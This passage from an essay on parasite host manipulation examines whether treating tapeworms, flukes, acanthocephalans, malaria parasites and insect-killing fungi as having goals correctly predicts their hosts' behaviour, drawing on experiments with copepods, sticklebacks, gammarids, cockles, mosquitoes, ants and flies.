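The simple calculation predicts more suppression in the fish than in the copepod, because the longer a parasite has to wait, the more it gains from a lower death rate. At the invented rate of 0.05 a day, about 5% of hosts survive a 60-day wait. Halving the rate raises that to about 22%, which makes the parasite's chances more than four times as good. Over 11 days, halving the rate improves its chances by only a third. Real sticklebacks and copepods die at different rates, but a long wait should still make protection valuable.

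Hafer and Milinski (2015), in *An experimental conflict of interest between parasites reveals the mechanism*, found no protection. On day 0, day 31 or both, they infected sticklebacks by feeding them copepods that carried a single tapeworm larva. Other fish ate only uninfected copepods. Later they put each fish alone in a tank with food, waited until it had taken two bloodworms, and dipped a model heron's head into the water. A cautious fish stays away from food after such a scare. They tested every fish four times, ten days apart, and recorded how soon it fed again and how much it ate in the next five minutes.

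Fish with tapeworms that were not yet infective never waited longer to feed again or ate less than uninfected fish. Where the two groups differed, the infected fish took more risks. Fish infected on day 31 fed again sooner than uninfected fish at the second test, when their tapeworms were 31 to 35 days old. Nearly all of those tapeworms probably weighed less than 25 milligrams, and an earlier study had found that tapeworms that small could not establish themselves in birds. The fish therefore began taking more risks while being eaten by a bird was still dangerous to the parasite.

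An earlier experiment that Hafer and Milinski describe came closer to the prediction. Infected sticklebacks reacted normally to a simulated bird until their tapeworms reached about 50 milligrams, and differently afterwards. That fits enhancement at the right time, but again there was no protection beforehand.

Hafer and Milinski explain the boldness by energy drain, meaning the energy a fish loses to a large and growing tapeworm. A hungry stickleback feeds sooner after a scare, and a bird can then catch it, without any signal from the tapeworm. They tested this in a further experiment with larger fish, which they either fed until full or starved for three days. If hunger causes the boldness, a tapeworm should have no effect on a full fish, and the full infected fish were no bolder than full uninfected ones. But the starved infected fish were no bolder than starved uninfected ones either,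 so infection had no effect on boldness that hunger could explain. Hafer and Milinski attribute this to the size of the fish, which would feel the drain less than the juveniles in the first experiment. They may be right, but the feeding experiment alone is weak evidence for their view, and it had only 6 to 11 infected fish in each group they analysed. Their case is stronger because two earlier studies of naturally infected sticklebacks had found boldness in hungry fish but not in full ones.

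The tapeworm protects a copepod but not a stickleback. Hafer and Milinski suggest that this is because the fish is usually too small when it becomes infected for the tapeworm to reach its infective size inside it. The fish has to go out and feed to grow, so a tapeworm that kept it in hiding would also keep it small. This is the disadvantage of suppression from the earlier calculation, and in the fish it may outweigh the benefit.

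The explanation is reasonable, but it came after the result. In 2014, someone who knew that the tapeworm "wants" to reach a bird and had evolved a way of protecting copepods would most likely have predicted that it protects the fish too. To predict that it doesn't, they would have needed to know how much growth a stickleback loses by hiding and how much the tapeworm loses as a result. One could test the explanation on fish that are already large when the tapeworm enters them, because their hiding should harm the tapeworm less. Even then, the tapeworm might not protect them. Large sticklebacks seldom eat copepods, so the tapeworm rarely meets them, and selection would have had little chance to produce a special response to them.

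### Two parasites in one host

A host containing two parasites at different stages provides a harder test of goal attribution. The older parasite is infective, and its attributed goal is for a predator to eat the host soon. The younger one is not yet infective and would die if the host were eaten now, so its attributed goal is for the host to survive longer. We can ask which of these conflicting goals the host's behaviour follows.

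The younger parasite has much more to lose. If a predator eats the host early, the younger parasite loses any chance to reproduce. If the host stays hidden, the older parasite has to wait and may have to compete with the younger one later, but it can still reproduce. An observer who reasons only from what each has to gain or lose would expect the younger parasite to fight harder, and would probably expect the host to stay safe.

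The two copepod studies included such pairs. Hafer and Milinski gave some copepods one tapeworm larva on day 0 and another on day 7. Between days 13 and 17, the older larva was infective and the younger one was not. During that time, copepods with only the older larva behaved measurably differently from copepods with only the younger one, which confirms that the two larvae had conflicting effects on the host. Copepods with both larvae behaved like those with only the older one, and these two groups did not differ significantly at any point in the experiment.

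The older larva is larger, so perhaps it produces more of whatever affects the copepod. To test this, the researchers gave other copepods one old larva and two young ones, which preliminary measurements suggested have about the same combined volume as the old one. The copepods still behaved as though only the older larva were there. Each mixed-infection group had only 18 to 28 copepods, so a slight effect from the younger larvae might have gone undetected, but they clearly did not have the large effect that a single young larva has alone.

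In the 2016 study, Hafer and Milinski combined the tapeworm with the roundworm. The results for copepods and two other hosts follow.

| Host | Older, infective parasite | Younger parasite, not yet infective | Behaviour of the host with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copepod | Tapeworm | Tapeworm (one or two) | As with the older one alone |
| Copepod | Roundworm | Roundworm | As with the older one alone |
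| Copepod | Roundworm | Tapeworm | As with the older one alone |
| Copepod | Tapeworm | Roundworm | In between just after the jolt, and as active as with the younger one alone once calm |
| Gammarid (a shrimp-like crustacean) | Acanthocephalan | Acanthocephalan | Mostly as with the older one, with a possible slight effect of the younger |
| Stickleback | Tapeworm | Tapeworm | Bolder than with the older one alone |

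The gammarid result comes from an experiment that Dianne and colleagues published in 2010, which Hafer summarises in the review. When both parasites belong to the same species, the older one has prevailed in every crustacean tested in this way. With two different species, the outcome depends on which species the older parasite is. A young roundworm kept part of its effect on a copepod that also held an infective tapeworm, but a young tapeworm kept none of its effect beside an infective roundworm.

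Hafer and Milinski slightly overstate the older tapeworm's success when they summarise the mixed pairs by saying that the infective parasite did better in both. About 15 minutes after the jolt, when conditions were calm, copepods with an old tapeworm and a young roundworm were no more active than copepods with the young roundworm alone, so the younger parasite's effect prevailed.

The roundworm changes copepods more than the tapeworm does, which explains some of this but not all of it. In the 2015 experiment, an infective tapeworm had no measurable effect on copepods when it was alone, yet it cancelled the strong effect of a younger tapeworm.

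Kinship does not explain the younger parasite's failure either. A larva might give way to a close relative for the same reason that the lancet fluke's brainworm gives up its own reproduction. But Hafer and Milinski always took the two tapeworms from different families, so the younger one had nothing to gain by yielding.

In 2015 they interpreted the result as sabotage, in which the older tapeworm actively blocks the younger one's effect. The older tapeworm would benefit by reaching the fish at the best time and before a competitor. They also explained why the younger tapeworm might not resist. If copepods with an infective larva seldom live long enough for a second larva to mature, selection cannot favour resistance, because the second larva will die whatever it does.

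By 2016 they preferred a simpler explanation. Each worm first suppresses the copepod's activity and later has to end that suppression. If it does so by releasing something that cancels the effect throughout the copepod, it will also cancel the effect of any other worm that works the same way. The older worm would then end the younger one's suppression as a side effect of ending its own. It would not need to detect the younger worm or to have evolved a way of dealing with it.

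This explanation fits how rarely larvae share a host. Few wild copepods carry even one *Schistocephalus* larva, and two are rare, though pairs may be more common under trees where infected birds roost. Dennett's argument for taking the intentional stance towards living things covers only situations that have occurred often during their evolution, so it gives us little reason to expect a well-designed response to a second larva. We have much more reason to expect a switch that each larva needs in every copepod. Nobody has yet identified the substance involved, if there is one, so the explanation remains a guess, though it accounts for most of the results with few assumptions.

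The goals do correctly predict when the parasites' conflict should end. In copepods that received one tapeworm on day 0 and another on day 7, activity rose for a second time between days 15 and 17, when the younger larva was reaching the infective stage. Copepods that received two larvae on the same day were also more active than copepods with one, but only after both larvae were infective. Those larvae came from different families too. The unrelated larvae could therefore be treated as one agent while both needed the same thing, although Okasha's condition, that goal attributions work when the parts of an organism share one overall end, might suggest otherwise.

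Conflicts also arise between parasites that need different final hosts. Hafer describes gammarids that carried two acanthocephalans, one that matures in fish and one that matures in birds. Gammarids with only the bird parasite swim nearer the surface, and those with only the fish parasite lose most of their aversion to light. Gammarids with both stayed at an intermediate depth but reacted to light as if they had only the fish parasite. Neither parasite's goal predicts this mixture. It would make sense if the parasites affect depth and light avoidance through partly separate mechanisms.

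Some gammarids carry both the bird acanthocephalan and a single-celled parasite that they pass to their offspring. The inherited parasite needs its host to survive and breed. Gammarids with both parasites stayed at about the same depth as those with only the inherited one, so the parasite that needed a living host prevailed, unlike the young larvae in copepods. But researchers collected these gammarids from the wild already infected, so the two groups may have differed before either parasite infected them.

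A description in terms of goals can correctly predict a pattern and still be wrong about its cause. Thomas and colleagues noticed that wild gammarids with a certain fluke behaved more normally if they also carried a roundworm that would die if its host did, as we would expect if the roundworm were sabotaging the fluke. But when the researchers removed the roundworms, the fluke's effect on behaviour did not return, and when they put roundworms back, it did not diminish. The pattern in the wild animals must have had some other cause.

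The mixed infections in sticklebacks are the clearest evidence against a goal. Hafer and Milinski reasoned that if tapeworms actively manipulate the fish, a younger tapeworm might fail to make the fish more cautious but should never make it bolder. Yet at the first two tests, fish with both an older and a younger tapeworm ate more after the heron's attack than fish with only the older one, and at the last test they resumed feeding sooner. The younger tapeworm was therefore raising the fish's risk of being eaten, which could only kill the tapeworm. Energy drain predicts this result, because two tapeworms take more energy from a fish than one, but no sensible goal for the younger tapeworm would predict it.

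### Did the goal predict when ants cling?

Ants infected with the lancet fluke also change their behaviour with time, but over hours rather than over the course of an infection. Gasque and Fredensborg (2023) watched infected ants in a Danish forest and linked their clinging to temperature. The ants held on to plants mostly early and late in the day, when it was cooler, and let go as it grew warm. On cool days many stayed attached all day.

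The condition for climbing makes sense if sheep graze during these hours and heat is the main danger at midday, but that explanation came after the observation. If the ants had clung at noon instead, someone could have explained it by saying that sheep also graze at noon, or that fewer spiders hunt then.

The temperature rule predicts that the ants will stay attached on cool days, and they do. If the fluke's effect followed the habits of sheep, the ants should come down between the sheep's meals whatever the weather. But the goal of reaching a sheep can also explain why they stay up, because an ant in no danger from heat loses little by waiting, and a sheep might come past at any hour. Since the goal could explain either result, it did not predict the one that occurred.

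The goal would be more useful if researchers used it as they did with the copepods, to predict a change over the course of the infection. They could infect ants on known days, keep them cool, and record when each ant first clings to a plant. An ant whose abdominal larvae cannot yet infect a sheep should stay down even in the cold, which the temperature rule alone does not predict.

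## Which predator or new host the change leads to

An infective parasite gains nothing when the wrong animal eats its host. If we suppose that a worm wants to enter a bird, we would therefore predict that it exposes its host to birds and not to fish. Biologists call manipulation *specific* when it increases predation by the next host more than predation by dead-end predators, and reasoning from the parasite's goal seems to lead to the prediction that manipulation will be as specific as possible.

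Selection can favor a change in the host that also gets many hosts eaten by fish, as long as more parasites reach birds than would without it. Whether more do depends on what would otherwise have happened to the hosts.

### What a badly aimed change is worth

In the earlier calculation, the chance that the right predator eats the host before something else kills it was *q* / (*q* + *w* + *o*), where *q*, *w* and *o* are the daily death rates from the right predator, dead-end predators and everything else. In an illustrative case where dead-end predators are the main danger, *q* is 0.02, *w* is 0.06 and *o* is 0.02. The table shows the parasite's chance in this case and in two variations.

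| Effect of the parasite | Starting rates | Both predation rates ten times lower | No deaths except by predators |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 7% | 25% |
| Triples both kinds of predation | 23% | 14% | 25% |
| Triples predation by the right predator only | 43% | 19% | 50% |
| Halves predation by dead-end predators only | 29% | 8% | 40% |

At the starting rates, tripling both kinds of predation slightly raises the parasite's chance of reaching a suitable host. The gain comes entirely from hosts that would otherwise have died of something else, so there is no gain if predators already cause every death. The parasite's chance can't rise above 25%, however careless the host becomes, because dead-end predators take three of every four hosts that are eaten.

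Where predators are scarce, the same unspecific change nearly doubles the parasite's chance of reaching the right host. The parasite can benefit even if the change increases predation by the wrong predator more than by the right one. At the low rates, a parasite that triples predation by birds, the right predator, still has a slightly better chance than without the change, even if it also increases predation by fish ninefold.

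A model in *Host manipulation as a parasite transmission strategy when manipulation is exploited by non-host predators* (Seppälä and Jokela, 2008) supports the same conclusion. Unspecific manipulation can benefit the parasite when hosts initially face little predation, but manipulation has to be more specific when the initial risk is high. The simple formula also leaves out any harm the parasite suffers from changing the host, and a gain of three percentage points might not outweigh that harm.

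So we can't predict how precisely the worm should target birds just from saying that it "wants to enter a bird". We also need all three rates, which may differ from one lake to the next.

### Gammarids near the surface

A parasite could, in principle, make its carrier more likely to reach a suitable next host in several ways. *No evidence for manipulation of Anopheles gambiae, An. coluzzii and An. arabiensis* (Nguyen, Vantaux and colleagues, 2017) lists three for malaria parasites in mosquitoes: changing what attracts the carrier, where it spends its time, or when it is active. The same three apply to parasites that need a predator to eat their carrier.

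*Polymorphus minutus*, an acanthocephalan that matures in ducks and other waterbirds, changes where its gammarid host spends time. Uninfected gammarids mostly stay near the bottom, while infected ones tend to rise. In earlier experiments, infected gammarids escaped faster than uninfected ones from a predatory invertebrate and hid more from fish, neither of which can host the parasite. The presence of such predators also seemed to trigger the rise to the surface. If that were right, a nearby fish would cause an infected gammarid to move towards the ducks.

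*Non-Specific Manipulation of Gammarid Behaviour by P. minutus Parasite Enhances Their Predation* tested this idea with mallards as the right predator and sticklebacks and minnows as the wrong ones. The researchers first let 70 infected and 70 uninfected gammarids choose between plain water and water that smelled of a predator. Both groups avoided both smells, and infection made no significant difference. If the parasite's goal were to reach a duck, we would expect infected gammarids to approach the duck smell, or at least to avoid it less.

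The researchers then measured how high the animals swam in small aquariums, on a scale from 10 (always in the bottom quarter) to 40 (always in the top quarter). Infected gammarids averaged 20.5 and uninfected ones 11. The smell of fish or mallard in the water did not affect either group.

A larger experiment used 12 tanks furnished like a riverbank, each with 50 infected and 100 uninfected gammarids. The researchers added a mesh-ended tube of live fish feeding on other gammarids to six tanks, and an empty tube to the other six. Later they added a mallard with its beak strapped shut to each tank. On average, 49% of the infected gammarids were in the top five centimetres, compared with 18% of the uninfected. When the researchers added the tube or the bird, most uninfected gammarids went to the bottom and many infected ones stayed where they were, and it made no difference whether the tube held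 fish.

Finally, the researchers unstrapped the beaks and let each mallard eat 50 gammarids. The birds ate a disproportionate number of infected ones, whether or not there were fish in the tank. In a second test, with the gammarids spread over shallow dishes so that none could be higher than another, the mallards ate infected and uninfected animals about equally. The mallards therefore seem to have eaten more infected gammarids in the tank because of their position, not because of the parasite's bright orange spot, which is visible through their skin. In an earlier experiment, mallards preferred gammarids painted orange, but the paint may have been more conspicuous than a real parasite.

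This is good evidence that *P. minutus* increases predation by the right predator, and that the gammarids do not adjust their behaviour to different predators. It is weaker evidence that the manipulation is unspecific in its results, despite the title, because the fish never had a chance to eat the gammarids. A gammarid that responds to every predator by staying near the surface may still be easier for a duck to reach than for a fish that feeds on the bottom.

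The fixed response may also suit the parasite better than a finely adjusted one. Waterbirds carry *P. minutus* long distances, to waters with different fish or none. In many of these waters, a gammarid that rose only when it smelled a particular fish would be useless to the parasite. The researchers say this hypothesis still needs testing.

### Cockles that feed the fish

The fluke *Curtuteria australis* also changes where its host ends up, but in this case the wrong predators benefit much more. Its larvae form cysts in the foot of the New Zealand cockle, the muscle it digs with. They mature in oystercatchers and other shorebirds. Cockles normally lie buried one to three centimetres deep. A heavily infected cockle that comes to the surface has trouble digging itself back in, and birds eat surfaced cockles five to seven times as often as buried ones. If we looked only at the birds, the goal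 of reaching them would seem to predict the outcome well.

In *Parasite-induced trophic facilitation exploited by a non-host predator*, Mouritsen and Poulin (2003) studied what else was eating the cockles on a sand flat in Otago Harbour. Small fish called spotties bite pieces off the foot and leave the cockle alive. Of 35 surfaced cockles, 83% had recent bites, compared with 14% of 36 buried ones, and the bitten surfaced cockles had lost about a fifth of the foot on average. The fish mainly bit the tip, where the cysts are about four times as dense as in the rest of the foot.

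The researchers also laid about 200 cockles on the surface in front of an underwater camera. In 52 minutes of recording, spotties made about four feeding attempts a minute at the cockles. They made only three attempts in total at a neighbouring patch with no cockles on the surface.

Mouritsen and Poulin think the cockles were not on the surface because of fish bites, although a cockle with a bitten foot digs badly. One reason is that surfaced cockles without bites still carried more larvae than unbitten buried ones. They had only six unbitten surfaced cockles, but their estimates of how many larvae the bitten ones had carried before being bitten agreed with this result.

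The researchers estimated that fish ate 17.1% of the fluke larvae in surfaced cockles and predatory whelks ate another 3.7%, while 2.5% reached a bird, the host they need next. Fish and whelks therefore ate about eight larvae for every one that reached a bird. Most of the others returned to the sand, because a cockle regrows its foot in about 18 days and can then dig again, as the new tissue contains few larvae. These numbers are rough because the whelk and bird figures rest on the researchers' unpublished predation rates, and because whelks can sometimes pass the parasite on.

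Whether eight to one counts as a failure depends on what happens to larvae in buried cockles. If birds eat surfaced cockles about six times as often as buried ones, only about 0.4% of the larvae in buried cockles would reach a bird over the same 18 days. However, larvae in buried cockles are much safer from fish and may still reach a bird later. The published figures don't show whether these advantages outweigh the lower chance of reaching a bird within the 18 days.

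Mouritsen and Poulin argue that the answer depends on what else the birds eat. Where oystercatchers live almost entirely on cockles, they have to eat roughly the same number whether the cockles are buried or not. Surfaced cockles carry no more larvae than buried ones once the fish have fed on them, so surfacing doesn't get more of the fluke's larvae into the birds there. The fish still remove about 14.5% of all its larvae in the cockles. This may be the case in the Avon-Heathcote Estuary, about 350 kilometres to the north, where cockles make up 90–95% of the oystercatchers' diet.

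Where the birds mostly eat worms and take a cockle when one is easy to reach, surfacing adds cockles to their diet. Mouritsen and Poulin watched the birds in Otago Harbour and think this happens there. They conclude that manipulation would then help the fluke no matter what proportion of larvae the wrong predators took, which is too strong, because fish that ate nearly every larva would leave almost none for the birds. But their main point holds. The same fluke may gain from surfacing in one bay and lose from it in another, although it needs the same bird in both, so it is hard to predict from the goal alone whether surfacing will help.

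### Snails on top of rocks in the morning

If predators in which a parasite can mature hunt in the same place as predators in which it can't, the parasite might still reach the right ones by making its host easier to catch at the time of day they feed. Levri and Lively reported a possible case in 1996, in a New Zealand freshwater snail infected with a fluke that matures in waterfowl. Infected snails tended to be on top of rocks early in the morning, when waterfowl feed, and were less exposed later in the day, when the danger came more from fish in which the fluke cannot live.

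This result comes closer to the naive prediction than anything in the gammarids or cockles, because the snails' exposure changes in a way that would favour the right predator. But it shows only where the snails were, and we would also need to know which animals ate them. The goal of reaching a duck also doesn't require a daily rhythm. A fluke could reach ducks by keeping its snail on top of the rock all day, and might do better that way where there were few fish.

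### Mosquitoes choosing between a person and a calf

To spread, malaria parasites need their mosquito to bite a suitable host before a predator eats it. *Plasmodium falciparum*, which causes the most severe form of human malaria, can develop only in humans and a few other apes, so a bite on a calf does not transmit it. Describing the parasite as wanting to get into a person therefore predicts that mosquitoes carrying infective parasites will prefer people to calves more strongly than uninfected mosquitoes do.

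Nguyen and colleagues tested this in Burkina Faso with three species of mosquito. They fed some mosquitoes on blood from children who carried the parasite, and others on the same blood, heated so that the parasites could not infect them. They then released both groups together into a box with two exit tubes. Fans blew air down the tubes from two outdoor tents, each holding a man, a calf or nothing. They tested some mosquitoes 5–8 days after feeding, when the parasites were immature, and others after 13–19 days, when the parasites had reached the salivary glands and could infect a person.

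Of the mosquitoes that flew up a tube when given a person and a calf, 72% of *Anopheles coluzzii*, 76% of *An. gambiae* and 88% of *An. arabiensis* chose the person. Infected and uninfected mosquitoes did not differ significantly in this choice in any of the three species, at either stage.

Two other results did not fit the goal of reaching a person. When *An. gambiae* chose between a calf and outdoor air, infected mosquitoes avoided the calf more than uninfected ones while the parasites were immature, and less once the parasites were infective. A parasite that needed a person should have caused the opposite change. *An. arabiensis* with infective parasites were also 17% to 29% less likely than uninfected ones to fly towards a smell, although the paper's summary reports that infection had no effect on this. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that infected *An. gambiae* may be short of resources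 and so less choosy, but they call this speculative.

The experiment could have missed a modest shift. Of 570 infected *An. gambiae*, only 105 left the release box, and these were split among three pairs of smells and two stages of infection. The experiment also tested only smells carried over a distance, and only in the evening, before the mosquitoes' midnight peak. A mosquito close to its victim also responds to heat, moisture and movement, and the parasite might affect those responses instead.

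Nguyen and colleagues' most interesting explanation is that the parasite had little to gain from changing which host the mosquitoes bit. If 72% of bites already go to people, raising that to 90% gives the parasite only a quarter more bites on people, whereas doubling the total number of bites would give it twice as many. Several earlier studies did find that mosquitoes with infective malaria parasites bite more. The researchers had expected *An. arabiensis* to be a better test of host choice because it often prefers cattle; in one study in Tanzania, about 90% went to cattle. But the population in Burkina Faso preferred people, so the test was never run on mosquitoes that usually choose cattle. Repeating it with the Tanzanian population would test the goal-based prediction much more fairly.

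### More predation, better aim, or protection

The claim that a parasite steers its host into the right predator can mean that predators in general eat more infected hosts, that the right predator eats more of them, or that the wrong predators eat fewer. In the formula, these are claims about *q* + *w*, *q* and *w* respectively, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The first claim has broad support. Hasik, de Angeli Dutra and colleagues (2022), in *Resetting our expectations for parasites and their effects on species interactions*, pooled 154 studies and found that parasites in general had no clear overall effect on how their hosts fared with other species, but trophically transmitted parasites made predation worse for their hosts. Sickness could explain some of this effect, and we can't tell from the result which predators benefited.

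There is also good evidence for the second claim in particular species. The mallards and oystercatchers both ate more infected hosts, and *Ecological consequences of manipulative parasites* (Lafferty and Kuris, 2012) reports that birds were 30 times more likely to eat infected killifish than uninfected ones. This comparison involved only birds, so it can't show whether predatory fish would have benefited as much. The 2026 analysis of parasitic worms, *The Evolution and Ecology of Host Manipulation in Helminth Parasites*, found that manipulation was stronger when the correct predator was present than when there was no predator.

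To test specificity, researchers have to expose the same kind of host to both sorts of predator. *Host manipulation by parasites in the world of dead-end predators* (Seppälä, Valtonen and Benesh, 2008) reports such a test with isopods, small crustaceans related to woodlice, whose parasite matures in perch. Perch ate more of the infected isopods than of the uninfected ones, and so did dragonfly larvae, in which the parasite dies, but the increase was larger for perch. The manipulation was therefore specific by the usual definition, even though it also increased the danger from dragonfly larvae.

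The third claim, that infected hosts become safer from the wrong predators, has the least support. At the starting rates in the illustration, a parasite would gain more from halving predation by dead-end predators than from tripling predation by all predators. Yet most of the cases show the opposite or no difference. Mouritsen and Poulin cite studies in which sticklebacks with the tapeworm *Schistocephalus* reacted to a predatory fish just as they reacted to a bird. They also describe mosquitoes infected with a fluke that made them easier prey for rodents, the fluke's next hosts, but not for guppies. Selection could not have produced that difference, because these mosquitoes never meet guppies in the wild. *Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii* reports that even *Toxoplasma gondii*, the parasite famous for drawing rodents to cats,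 made mice less afraid of predators in general.

Part of the imbalance may arise because researchers studied predation enhancement for years before paying much attention to suppression. A review, *When trophically-transmitted parasites combine predation enhancement with predation suppression*, considers whether some parasites, even after reaching the infective stage, might protect their hosts from predators that are unsuitable as the next host.

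The best candidate is again *P. minutus*, because fish ate fewer of the infected gammarids in earlier experiments. But the researchers who tested the parasite with mallards point out that this protection could be a lucky side effect. Fish that feed on the bottom can't reach a gammarid near the surface, and one that hardly moves is harder for fish to spot. The rise to the surface may have evolved only because it gets the parasite into ducks, and it would still reduce the danger from bottom-feeding fish. An experimenter could test this by offering fish infected and uninfected gammarids at the same depth. If the fish still ate fewer infected ones, height could not be the reason, though the gammarids' stillness might be.

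## Where and when hosts die when a parasite spreads by spores

A fungus that kills an insect and spreads by spores needs those spores to land on another insect of the right kind, but it does not need a predator to eat the body. If we say the fungus wants to disperse its spores, we would expect the host to die where the fungus can grow, high enough for the spores to travel, and at a time of day that suits growth or release. We would also expect something to hold the body in place, since a body that falls off a plant loses those advantages.

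Some of these requirements can conflict. *Ophiocordyceps unilateralis*, a fungus that infects carpenter ants in tropical forests, sheds its sexual spores from a stalk that grows out of the back of the dead ant's head. It starts making these spores a week or two after the ant dies. Let *G* be the chance that the fungus matures in a given place, and *A* the number of ants that its spores could reach from there. The place is worth roughly *G* × *A* to the fungus.

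In a Thai forest where biologists have studied the ant-infecting fungus in detail, infected ants come down from the treetops and die just above the ground. Talk of scattering spores draws attention to height instead. *The Wizards of Mind Control*, in Nautilus, describes infected ants climbing to a raised branch, the "perfect vantage point" for raining spores on new hosts. *Mind Control* (Libersat, Kaiser and Emanuel, 2018) describes the ant climbing to the top of a tree or plant.

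### Moving the dead ants

The ants in that forest, *Camponotus leonardi*, nest in the canopy. *The Life of a Dead Ant* (Andersen, Gerritsma and colleagues, 2009) reports the positions of 51 that had died of the fungus, at an average height of 25 centimetres above the ground. All were on the underside of a leaf, 98% had their jaws in a vein, and most were on the north-northwest side of their sapling. The air within a metre of the ground was cooler, damper and less variable than the air from five metres up.

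The researchers then moved ants that had just died and had fungus starting to grow on them. They took 16 off their leaves and laid them on the ground. Fourteen disappeared within a day, probably taken by scavengers or washed away by heavy rain. The fungus grew abnormally on the other two, which soon disappeared as well. The researchers raised seven more ants, still attached to their leaves, to a height of 15 metres on a board under a protective metal plate. None of these disappeared, but the fungus turned grey instead of brown, stopped growing by the end of the second week and never produced a stalk.

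For comparison, the researchers photographed 24 dead ants that they had left in place. Stalks began to form on these ants as early as the second day and were about ten millimetres long after a week.

Moving an ant's body after death can test whether the location benefits the fungus, because it changes the fungus's surroundings but not the infection or anything the ant did. The positions of the bodies alone could not have shown this benefit, since an ant too ill to climb might end up on a low plant, and the fungus might have grown just as well elsewhere. Comparing bodies where they were found would also be inconclusive, because ants that die in unusual places may have had unusual infections.

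Andersen and colleagues don't describe taking any ants down and putting them back at 25 centimetres, so we can't tell how much harm the handling did. This matters most for the ants on the ground, which had lost their leaves. The metal plate may also have kept the canopy ants drier. But later field experiments support the main result. In *Insect circadian plasticity as a proposed target*, a review of how parasites affect their hosts' daily rhythms, Dopp and de Bekker (2025) report that moving ants killed by a related fungus halted its development completely, and that changing the light around such ants reduced the number of spore-bearing stalks.

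The place where the ants die is good for growth but poor for reaching other ants. In three months, Andersen and colleagues found only three trails of healthy ants at ground level, and the spores fall on only about one square metre below the body. An observer who considered only reaching ants would have wrongly predicted that infected ants stay in the canopy, where the number of ants walking past makes no difference if *G* is close to zero. Near the ground *A* is small, and Andersen and colleagues suggest that the fungus makes up for this by shedding spores over a long period.

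A related fungus in Brazil faces less of a conflict because its host usually nests at the base of trees and forages on the forest floor. *Disease Dynamics in a Specialized Parasite of Ant Societies* describes five dense patches of dead ants there, each around a single colony. These infected ants climb the vegetation, as in the popular account. We can attribute the same goal to both fungi, but infected ants climb down in Thailand and up in Brazil, so we can predict the direction only if we know where the healthy ants live.

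In the Thai forest the fungus also infects a few ants of another genus, *Polyrhachis*. These ants bite leaves too, but at heights that average 78 centimetres and vary much more. Andersen and colleagues suggest that the fungus is less well adapted to this rare host, but they did not test whether it grows worse at that height.

### Biting at noon

In *Behavioral mechanisms and morphological symptoms of zombie ants dying from fungal infection*, Hughes, Andersen and colleagues (2011) followed infected ants in the same forest to find out how they reach such a precise height. The ants wandered over low plants, had convulsions that often made them fall to the ground, and then climbed another sapling. When the researchers put 13 healthy ants on the ground, a spider ate one and the rest went back up towards the canopy, typically reaching a tree trunk within half an hour.

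Hughes and colleagues suggest that the convulsions stop infected ants from returning to the canopy. They found no sign that the ants measured their height or compared leaves. If they are right, an ant can die at a suitable height without the ant or the fungus detecting that the air there is damp.

The researchers also found that the muscles that work the jaws waste away around the time of the final bite, which locks the jaws and keeps the body in place. On 27 of 29 leaves, the jaws had cut into the main vein. This fits the prediction that something should attach the body to the plant.

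The final bites of 16 ants clustered around solar noon, when the sun is highest. Hughes and colleagues had also searched early in the morning, late in the afternoon and at night without finding any infected ants on the move, so the pattern was not due to when they looked. They had not predicted this timing, as their two hypotheses concerned whether the wandering brings ants to a suitable place and whether the jaw muscles change.

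The goal of spreading spores gives no obvious reason to predict that ants would bite at noon. The fungus takes so long to make its sexual spores that a bite at noon rather than midnight hardly affects when it releases them. Heat and dry air harm the young fungus, which is a reason to expect a bite in the evening. The ant can also live for up to six hours after biting, so the time of the bite does not give the time of death.

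Dopp and de Bekker suggest that infected ants settle around noon because these fungi need particular light levels under the canopy, which an ant may be more likely to find when the sun is strongest. This is possible, but biologists looked for a reason after they already knew the hour. The hour also varies with the species. According to *Viral- and fungal-mediated behavioral manipulation of hosts*, a 2024 review, ants infected with *Ophiocordyceps* die around either dawn or solar noon. All these fungi need to spread their spores, so that need alone can't explain the difference.

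### Flies that die at sunset

The hour of a host's death should affect a fungus's spread more if the fungus releases its spores soon afterward. *Entomophthora muscae* kills flies around sunset and fires most of its spores within the next 12 hours. It does best in cool, damp air, which is most common at night. Someone who knew only how soon the fungus fires its spores and what air suits it could have predicted that flies would die near nightfall.

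But biologists had already known about the sunset deaths for decades when Torres Ulloa, Roy and colleagues (2025) went through the possible reasons in a preprint, *Evidence that Entomophthora muscae controls the timing of host death*. One possible reason is that sleeping flies can't groom spores off, but experiments with bacteria suggest that flies resist infection best after dark. Torres Ulloa and colleagues think that physical conditions matter more, such as damp air, less wind and the absence of ultraviolet light, which can damage the unpigmented fungus. They did not test whether flies that die at sunset lead to more new infections.

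*Robust manipulation of the behavior of Drosophila melanogaster by a fungal pathogen* (Elya, Lok and colleagues, 2018) describes the last hours of an infected fruit fly. The fly climbs, extends its mouthparts, which stick it in place, and raises its wings out of the way of the spores. This is close to what we would expect if the fungus had the goal of spreading its spores. Virus-infected caterpillars also climb before they die, which might seem to confirm the prediction.

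Elya, Lavrentovich and colleagues (2023), in *Neural mechanisms of parasite-induced summiting behavior in 'zombie' Drosophila*, found that infected flies do not always climb before they die. The researchers kept the flies in small sloping chambers with food at the lower end. The flies stayed near the food until about two and a half hours before death, then walked much faster and on average moved up. When the researchers put the food at the upper end, the flies had the same burst of walking but on average moved down.

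Much of the climb therefore seems to happen because a fly that starts at the bottom and walks a lot will usually end up higher. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because flies that started in the middle of a longer sloping chamber moved slightly upwards. Still, the prediction from the goal that an infected fly would always climb would have been wrong for the chamber with food at the top.

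Elya and colleagues then looked for the parts of the fly that produce the walking. They silenced different sets of neurons or disabled different genes in about 200 lines of flies. Silencing a group of about 12 neurons, nearly all in a part of the brain that controls hormones, reduced the final burst by 60%. These neurons connect to a gland that makes juvenile hormone, which affects insect development and behaviour. Destroying the gland reduced the burst by 72%, as expected if the neurons act through it. Switching on the neurons made healthy flies walk much more.

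The fungus may trigger the final burst of walking by changing the fly's blood. When Elya and colleagues transferred blood from flies in their final burst into other flies, the recipients walked about 40% further than controls for part of the next hour and a half. The evidence for the hormone's role is weaker. Chemicals that mimic the hormone did not strengthen the burst or restore it in flies with a damaged gland, although the researchers may have given them at the wrong time.

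### What happens when the light or the neurons change

Suppose that researchers switch infected flies to constant darkness, which the fungus would not meet in the wild. To predict when the flies will die, we would need to know how the fungus detects night as well as that it "wants" to release its spores then. The deaths should lose their rhythm if the fungus responds directly to fading light, but keep one if it has an internal clock.

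Torres Ulloa and colleagues found that flies that spent their last days in darkness still died in a rhythm, with deaths on successive days about 21 hours apart. At that rate, the deaths would happen at about midday outside after two days, but the fungus needs damp night air. In constant light, the deaths were spread through the day.

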